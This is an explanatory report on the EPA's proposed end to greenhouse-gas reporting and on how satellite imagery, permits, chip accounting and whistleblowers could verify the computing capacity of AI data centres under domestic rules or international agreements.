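The Clean Air Act lets the EPA demand information for certain purposes, such as writing emission standards or finding violations. In its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), the agency's main argument is a legal one, that a continuous duty to report needs a closer link to one of those purposes and that it has never used most of the data to regulate. Its fallback is that even if the law permits the programme, the agency may choose to end it. Jenks and Dewey consider the difference important because a future government could easily restore the programme under the fallback, but not if the courts accept the main argument.

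The agency also objects to the cost, which it estimates at $303 million a year, or about $37,000 per reporter. Zeldin called the programme "nothing more than bureaucratic red tape" in an EPA press release (2025). The agency says it could ask the relevant companies directly if it needed data for a new rule. It also points to an official survey of manufacturers' energy use, conducted every four years, which it admits is less detailed. These alternatives are also self-reports, so the proposal would replace regular self-reports with occasional ones.

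The EPA considered making the programme voluntary but decided against it, partly because companies might submit incomplete reports that the agency could not properly verify. It accepts that oil and gas reports will be necessary again in 2034, when a charge on methane emissions is due to begin. Congress told the agency to base that charge on empirical data, so the EPA's 2024 reporting rule required operators to include in their reports releases of 100 kilograms an hour or more, including those that outside groups detect.

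Some of the companies that bear the cost want to keep at least part of the programme. National Law Review (2026) says these companies told the EPA that the reports help them comply with foreign laws and show that their products have low emissions. Jenks and Dewey give the example of gas companies, which need credible data to sell to some buyers. The EPA could therefore stop asking American gas producers for reports just as the EU starts to demand equivalent ones. Senators from both parties have urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, partly because of its effect on investment in carbon capture.

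CSIS argues that private data could not replace the programme and cites research finding that companies that report under it pay lower interest on loans. These companies may differ from others in ways that also matter to lenders, so reporting may not fully explain the lower rates. CSIS also suggests making the programme voluntary as a compromise, but another study it cites found that lenders gave voluntary disclosures less weight.

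If the federal reporting rules were repealed, states could keep some of the reports. New York has adopted its own programme, and California's rules would survive because they refer to a fixed version of the federal methods. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities could become obsolete because they refer to the federal methods without fixing a version. Colorado designed its own forms when the federal system was not ready for the 2025 data. With separate state programmes, a company that operates in several states might have to calculate the same emissions in several ways. New York already compares gases by their warming effect over 20 years, while California and the federal programme use 100 years.

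### Can satellites fill the gap?

Environmental Health News suggests that satellites and aircraft can help fill the gap, naming EMIT, Carbon Mapper and Climate TRACE. They can for some large sources, but the programme's reporting threshold shows how much they would miss. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a site that emits only methane must report once it releases about 890 tonnes a year. Released steadily, that is about 100 kilograms an hour, again too little for EMIT to detect. Oil and gas production is harder still to monitor this way, because the programme treats all of a company's wells in one geological basin as a single facility. The company could pass the threshold without any one well producing a detectable plume.

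Satellites could nevertheless contribute most in oil and gas, since they can detect the sector's largest methane leaks. The sector also accounts for $256 million of the programme's annual cost. The other 46 categories, which include the fuel suppliers and injection sites, together cost about $47 million a year. Most of the saving would therefore come from reports that satellites could partly replace.

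Large power stations are a partial exception, because they would still report their carbon dioxide under the Acid Rain Program. Private trackers also depend on such data. Crosswalk, a company that offers emissions data to local governments, takes its power-sector figures from the EPA and the Energy Information Administration, according to S&P Global (2025).

Satellites also depend on government decisions. In September 2025, the same month as the EPA's proposal, Atmos noted reports that the Trump administration wanted NASA to decommission two satellites that monitor carbon dioxide.

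## Estimating the computing capacity of known data centres

Owners of power stations and gas wells have filed emissions reports for decades. The largest AI data centres are only a few years old, and much of what the public knows about them comes from their owners' announcements. A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, and the biggest use as much electricity as a city. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator removes with rows of large cooling machines on the roof or beside the walls. Satellites can photograph these machines, but not the chips indoors.

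Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates computing capacity from this cooling equipment. By late November 2026 it had published estimates for 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. IT power is the electrical power available to a data centre's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how its analysts get from an image to a number of chips:

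1. They identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower evaporates water and has a few much larger fans.
2. They count the units and the fans and measure how wide the fans are, which takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.
3. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical relation they found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
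4. They convert the total cooling capacity into IT power.
5. They infer the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened.
6. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs.

The formula for the fourth step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove. Suppose an image shows 50 chillers that can each remove 2.2 megawatts of heat, and the overhead is 1.1. The chillers can remove 110 megawatts in total, and dividing by the overhead gives 100 megawatts of IT power. To estimate the power of the whole facility, Epoch normally multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run efficient buildings, and by 1.4 for others. The site in this example would therefore need 120 or 140 megawatts from the grid or its own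 generators.

### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips then follows from a second formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses up to 700 watts, but with both overheads it needs about 1.45 kilowatts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power can therefore run about 69,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives similar figures for xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2024 the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

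Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so Epoch converts them all to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch believes most of the largest training runs use. A newer Nvidia chip, the B200, is about two and a half times as fast, so 40,000 of them count as roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

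Product names and data sheets make it easy to misjudge a data centre's capacity by a factor of two. Nvidia usually quotes speeds that assume the chip can skip some of the calculations. Most users can't take advantage of this, so Epoch halves the quoted speeds. Nvidia also sells a "superchip" called the GB200, which contains two B200s. Epoch has found that when a company announces 50,000 GB200 chips, it usually means 50,000 B200s, not 100,000.

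Most owners haven't disclosed which chips their sites contain, and images can't show this. Epoch AI infers the chip type from its estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. This inference can affect the capacity estimate more than the number of fans does. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) assigns 79 megawatts of IT power to each of five buildings in Nebraska, two of them not yet built, but very different computing capacities.

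| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The buildings that open later get more efficient chips. An owner could multiply the first building's computing capacity by replacing its chips with newer ones, without adding any cooling fans.

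The same uncertainty shows up between sites. Epoch gives three Google data centres 237 megawatts each, but its capacity figures are 199,000 H100-equivalents for Omaha, 339,000 for a site in Iowa (Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, 2026) and 101,000 for another in Nebraska (Epoch AI's *Google Papillion*). Some of that spread may come from changes in Epoch's assumptions, because it updates its pages at different times. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gave the first two buildings 108,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, while the later version gives 88,000 for the same month and the same power.

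### How far off the estimates can be

The specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere between half and twice what Epoch AI predicts, depending on its operating conditions. A chiller removes less heat on a hot day, for example. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice and estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five.

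Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch then adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so the match is weak evidence of how well the model would perform at a new site.

The best-documented check is at Omaha. In an image of one building, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so that flow corresponds to about 212 megawatts, within 1 per cent of Epoch's estimate.

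That result supports the estimate of cooling but not the step from cooling to IT power. Epoch lists the Omaha buildings at 79 megawatts of IT power each. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by an overhead of 1.2 would give about 175, so Epoch must have relied on other evidence for the lower figure. A building can have much more cooling than its computers need, perhaps because the owner wants spare towers for breakdowns or plans to install hotter chips later. Cooling capacity is therefore a better guide to the most a site could run than to what its owner has installed.

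Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove more heat per fan, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Nobody would have had the same reason to doubt an estimate of 300 megawatts for a building whose true figure was 200.

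The model does not cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans on the outside. One of these data centres can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

### Company figures inside the estimates

Epoch also uses building permits, air quality permits and company statements. Data centres usually need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power each produces. Many owners install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a guide to the site's peak power, but a growing number of the largest sites have much less backup. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

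Permit applications are self-reports, since the owner or its contractors write them. They are still useful for checking announcements because the company writes them for a different audience and purpose. A company that wants to impress investors may exaggerate its capacity in a press release, but it has less reason to exaggerate its pollution to an air regulator. If the two figures conflict, at least one needs explaining. Even if they agree, both may come from the same internal plan, which the company may later change.

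Epoch had six estimates for the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI as part of the Stargate project. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Some came from reported power figures and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. The agreement is reassuring, but estimates that start from the site's reported power capacity or number of chips could share an error, because Crusoe, the site's developer, published information on both in the same report.

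At Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, company figures have largely replaced images as the basis for estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) records that the site had 121 chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later reported a first group of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power" in its S-1, the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Epoch took this figure to cover the servers alone and multiplied it by an overhead of 1.14 to get the 239 megawatts of IT power that it now lists. The estimate from the chiller count was about 16 per cent lower, which is close for an estimate based on overhead images.

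Epoch's figure for June 2026, 946 megawatts, also follows from the S-1. The filing's totals add up to at least 830 megawatts, and 830 times 1.14 is 946. Epoch's separate calculations support about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the gas turbines. The 946-megawatt figure therefore comes mostly from SpaceX's own reporting rather than from satellite measurement, although the images make a far lower figure hard to believe.

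An S-1 is a better source than a social media post, because investors can sue over false statements in it. In January 2026 Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch's current estimate for that month is 239 megawatts of IT power, or at most about 335 megawatts for the whole facility with its usual allowance for non-IT power. Epoch estimates that the site passed a gigawatt of total power by June and will have 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027.

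Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published two months before Musk's post, it expected the site to pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026. xAI itself was projecting that the work would take only 12 months. Forecasts still depend on the builder's schedule, even though an image can contradict a claim about what is already there.

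### A press release in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared companies' statements about two sites with images of those sites. Its author had helped annotate Epoch's images, so it is not an outside review of Epoch's method.

The company Khazna is building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a marked perimeter and disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate.

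A Khazna press release of 21 April 2025 reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from 28 May and 10 June show builders still covering the foundations with what look like concrete slabs. In August the steel frame was nearing completion, but part of the eastern end was still bare. The phrase "steel structures" is vague, and the Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by it, so the images cannot completely disprove the claim.

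Khazna also changed its timetable. In October 2024 it said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it gave December 2026 for the first phase. The later date was more realistic, since data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and it fitted the progress in the images. None of these announcements was a mandatory report, and the images don't show whether Khazna was misleading anyone or just too hopeful.

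xAI used gas turbines to help power Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis. The company's permit paperwork covered 15 turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have shown how many there were, since the turbines have round exhaust stacks and stand in neat rows. After public complaints, xAI began removing some of them. The local authority approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and an image from October shows 12.

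The turbines were easy to count, but it was harder to establish whether they were legal. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and calls the 35 a clear violation. xAI maintained that it was complying with the law. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over what they called unpermitted generation. It also reports that regulators just across the state line in Mississippi allowed xAI to run turbines for a year without a permit, so the same photograph taken there would not have shown a breach. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* later reported that the EPA had found xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law.

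A photograph of a turbine also doesn't show whether it is running. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, but aerial thermal images that campaigners took that spring showed heat coming from 33.

The power supply gives another upper limit on a site's computing capacity. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, estimates the capacity of Colossus 1's 12 remaining turbines at about 16.5 megawatts each, or 198 megawatts in total. The site also gets about 300 megawatts from the grid, bringing its supply to roughly 500 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates 340 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying that by 1.4 to cover cooling and other overhead gives 476 megawatts for the whole facility, just within the limit. The grid figure originally came from the local utility, so it is more independent than a statement from xAI, and images of the finished substation support it.

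### Capacity and use

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts can't easily tell how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show the chips, but replies that they can still independently verify visible equipment and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

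Epoch's results favour that reply on power capacity. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 300-megawatt site from a one-gigawatt site, as the dispute over Colossus 2 showed. Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips still hold, since Epoch usually gets the chip type from ownership estimates or company statements. Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, may help a little. The foundations can show where the rows of servers will stand, which an analyst could use to estimate how many servers will fit.

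But a regulator that wants to know about a training run needs to know how much computing its developer did, which is different from how much the building could do. Training compute is usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single calculations such as multiplying two numbers), and this is also the unit that laws use when they set thresholds for large training runs. The 69,000 H100s in the invented 100-megawatt site have a combined peak speed of about 1.37 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they average 35 per cent of their peak. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform:

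1.37 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the owner gave one training run 5 per cent of that capacity and used the rest to serve customers, the run would use only about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares this with the effect of errors in the capacity estimate. The chips in the first phase of Colossus 2 need about 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| What is in the building | H100-equivalents in use | FLOP in 90 days |
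|---|---|---|
| 71 MW of H100s | 49,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 MW of H100s | 69,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 140 MW of the chips in Colossus 2 | 163,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 MW of H100s, with 5% used for one training run | 3,450 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

Mistakes about the power and the chip type together change the total by a factor of about three. The share of computing that goes to one training run changes it by a factor of 20 in this example, without any visible difference outside the building, so sharper images would improve the estimate of capacity but wouldn't reveal that share. The assumption that the chips run at 35 per cent of their peak can't be checked from images either. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit numbers, the same chips at the same percentage of their peak would perform half as many operations.

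A data centre that looks finished may not yet contain its computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A finished 100-megawatt building with working fans could therefore lack $2.6 billion worth of equipment that its owner is still waiting for.

Some images show that a site is running. In one image used in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, many of the fans have coloured streaks because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the turning blades move in between. Cars were also parked at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* relies partly on visible steam. Where there is no such sign, Epoch estimates the opening date from construction progress. For example, it judged the first Omaha building to be operating six months after its roof was finished.

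These signs are much weaker evidence of how much of its capacity a site is using. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts cannot determine how fast a cooling tower's fans are spinning. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, but this is a typical range, not a measurement of each site.

Thermal satellites might narrow the gap, since nearly all the power that computers use becomes heat. The British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* quotes SatVu, which sells such images, as saying that they give "an objective view of operational activity as it occurs". The image described in the article is of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. A megawatt of mining gives off as much heat as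 a megawatt of AI training, so heat output alone cannot show which of the two a site is doing.

A complete change of user may also not be visible in images. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using it by 1 June. In an image from 15 June, Epoch found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels next to the building. Epoch knew about the new user only because Anthropic had announced the deal.

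## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Epoch AI could count the chillers at Colossus 2 because the site's location was public. If a law or treaty required owners to declare their AI computing capacity, a regulator would also have to search for data centres that owners had not declared.

### Confirming one site and searching a country

An analyst searching a country for undeclared data centres has to tell them apart from all its warehouses and factories, whereas confirming a declared site involves examining only one building. Epoch AI looks for three features together: outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. Ordinary buildings often have one of these, such as backup generators at hospitals or substations at large factories. The features also vary between countries. In China, for example, a substation often sits inside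 its own building, with only the cables visible.

Suppose a program recognises nine out of ten data centres in satellite images and mistakes 1 per cent of other buildings for data centres. If a regulator is already 90 per cent sure that a declared site is a data centre, a flag from the program raises that probability to 99.9 per cent. The regulator then runs the program on a region with 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centres. The program flags nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 other buildings, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Searching a second region of the same size with no hidden data centres would add about 1,000 more false alarms.

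A second kind of evidence can shorten the list. If inspectors use electricity records to rule out 95 per cent of the false alarms in the first region, but also wrongly rule out one of the nine real sites, they have 58 buildings to visit instead of about 1,000.

Mandatory declarations also shorten the list of sites to investigate, because the regulator can cross off every declared site. If a large AI data centre is missing from the declarations, its absence is evidence of a violation. Without a duty to declare, an analyst who finds an unfamiliar 50-megawatt data centre learns only that it exists. Satellite searches therefore work better alongside mandatory reports than in place of them.

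Analysts usually start with a lead. After learning from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Searching for one site sometimes reveals others. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

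### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covered 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's estimate of its coverage that month as 15 per cent. By mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database had 86 sites and covered 44 per cent.

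The interval is wide partly because nobody knows worldwide capacity exactly. Epoch compares the capacity of the sites it has found with an estimate of the worldwide total based on chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that this total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which would need more than 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch built the sales figures from financial reports and analysts' estimates, so its estimate of how much its search has missed relies partly on what companies report about themselves.

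Epoch covers 46 per cent of capacity, concentrating on the largest sites and, with some exceptions, on those that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share. Much of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that no journalist has written about, so the gap doesn't mean that owners are hiding it.

States also have sources that Epoch lacks. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and governments can demand sales and electricity records from companies on their territory. But Epoch finds most of its sites through announcements, news reports and existing databases, and a secret government project would produce few of those leads. Epoch's coverage is therefore a poor guide both to what a state could detect and to how often satellites would find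 a site whose owner wanted to hide it.

### How small a site can satellites find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre can be before each detection method fails. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. They compared satellite and aerial images, electricity monitoring, intercepted communications, vibration and noise sensors, and information from people and documents. They concluded that if nobody is trying to hide them, sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, and that smaller ones are much harder to find.

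The table combines their description of the cooling equipment with power and computing figures derived from Epoch's conversion factors, assuming the chips are H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed.

| H100s | IT power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment is common | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 17 days |
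| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 170 days |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings | 4.6 years |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. But the country has millions of commercial buildings, and 3 per cent is 30,000 in every million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the type of tower to narrow the search, because a data centre of this size has tall arrays on the ground, while many other buildings have smaller units on the roof.

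Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer developed to recognise data centres. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four cases are weak evidence, since a program that found half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or secret capabilities might reveal smaller sites. They are less confident about sites that owners actively conceal, and cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

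A site at this limit, with 10,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, would perform about 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 17 days and 10²⁶ in about 170. Proposed rules differ on whether that is too much. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four would ban training runs above a fixed total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The site would reach the lowest of these totals in about 40 hours and the highest in more than four and a half years.

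Satellites detect a data centre's cooling equipment, so their detection limit depends on the site's power rather than its computing capacity. Ten megawatts can run about 6,900 H100s. With chips as efficient as those Epoch expects in the last building at Google's Omaha site, due in July 2028, 10 megawatts would support about 51,000 H100-equivalents. The amount of computing that satellites can miss will therefore grow even if they keep finding every site above 10 megawatts.

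### Counting the chips

A regulator can also start from the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and ask where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying on this method more than on searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, so monitoring production is comparatively easy. Most data centres contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to other kinds of computing at the time. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would therefore waste most of their trips, and some governments would refuse them entry to buildings that run classified networks.

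Chip accounting works like a stocktake. Suppose sales records show that a country has bought a million AI chips. Owners declare 970,000 and prove that they have scrapped another 10,000, which leaves 20,000 unexplained, enough to fill two sites of 10,000. But if the sales records may be wrong by 2 per cent, there may be no missing chips. To rule out a single site of 10,000 in this example, the records must be accurate to within 1 per cent.

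Existing records are far from that standard. By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them, but had identified sites for only 15 per cent of the total. Tracing owners is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

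Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours.

Smuggling makes the accounts less reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The difference between those figures would be enough to fill dozens of undeclared sites with 10,000 chips each.

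The accounts should become more reliable once tracking begins. If an authority follows every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, it only has to search for chips bought before the rules took effect. Those chips also matter less as they age and newer ones overtake them.

### Electricity, insiders and inspectors

AI chips use a lot of electricity at a fairly steady rate all day, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. An electricity company could easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but could not tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads, as do many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. A foreign government would also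 need the electricity company's cooperation to see its records, which leave out power that a site generates for itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent sources, so that each can rule out the other's false alarms. The two sources are less independent for small sites. At about one megawatt, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets look like data centres from above and use electricity at a similarly steady rate. Both methods would therefore wrongly flag many of the same buildings, so in the earlier example the electricity records would rule out fewer than 95 per cent of the false alarms.

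People who work on a secret project can report it no matter how small the building is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests paying those who do, as US financial regulators do. In 2018 three insiders shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money.

A large project has many potential informants. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. With 50 people, it would be about 40 per cent. A government could also choose staff for their loyalty, and Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to be involved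 as AI systems take over more of the work.

All these methods identify suspected data centres, which someone then has to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that a large data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so a visit can confirm whether a site is one. They suggest, for example, that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Inspections cannot replace the search, though, because inspectors need an address and permission to enter.

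### Four designs for an international agreement

Researchers have combined these methods in different ways. The table compares how four designs use self-reports and satellites.

| Design | Self-reports | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Not among its ten methods | One of five methods that a state can use alone |
| Scher and Thiergart | A starting point, confirmed by inspectors | Less reliable than tracking chips |
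| Baker and colleagues | Owners declare large clusters and how they use them | A supplement that a determined state could evade |
| Scher and colleagues | The foundation | An independent check on large sites |

The early list by Wasil and colleagues consists of methods for catching a party that is hiding something, which is probably why it leaves out mandatory reports. It groups the ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence on its own. It needs another state's permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two methods depend on new chip features that would report a chip's location or any unauthorised use. Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images were particularly promising because computers give off heat that is hard to mask. They did not expect any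 method to be reliable alone, but hoped that each would cover some of the others' gaps.

Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare their chips and let inspectors count them, with security cameras to make sure none leave the building afterwards. Built-in features could take over some of this work in later chips. A chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers messages from servers in known places, though current chips may not be secure enough to prevent false answers. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres, and think this might be enough for domestic regulation, where the adversary is a company rather than a state.

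According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must establish that the declared computing happened as described and followed the rules, that nobody used a declared site for something else, and that no undeclared site exists. A rational cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 30 per cent chance of finding an undeclared one, the cheat will build an undeclared site. Better monitoring inside declared sites would then do little to deter cheating.

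To find undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They class satellite images and inspections as supplements because a determined state could evade both. Satellites could still help even if they find nothing, because hiding a site from them may require specialist contractors and more staff, any of whom could reveal it. Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soon, while most of the technical methods in the study need years of development.

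The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the four. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to declare every such group, and authorities would check the declarations against sales records. Authorities would register the sites in stages: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day, above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years.

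For checks between countries, the draft rates satellites as very useful for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. It rates mandatory reports, sales records and whistleblowers as very useful down to 16. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, and the one for mandatory reports depends on owners and governments filing them honestly.

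The smallest group that the draft covers is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can mostly find. Satellites could still check a large share of the computing capacity, because most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres. But satellites could not show that the thousands of smaller declarations were complete. For the same reason, satellites could not replace declarations in any of the three designs that use them.

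### Small, distributed, underground and orbital computing

Small sites are likely to become more important. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 two years later. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller sites.

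Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together have as many chips as one very large site. Each would need about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect it reliably. They think such a run might cost about 30 per cent more, which a state could afford.

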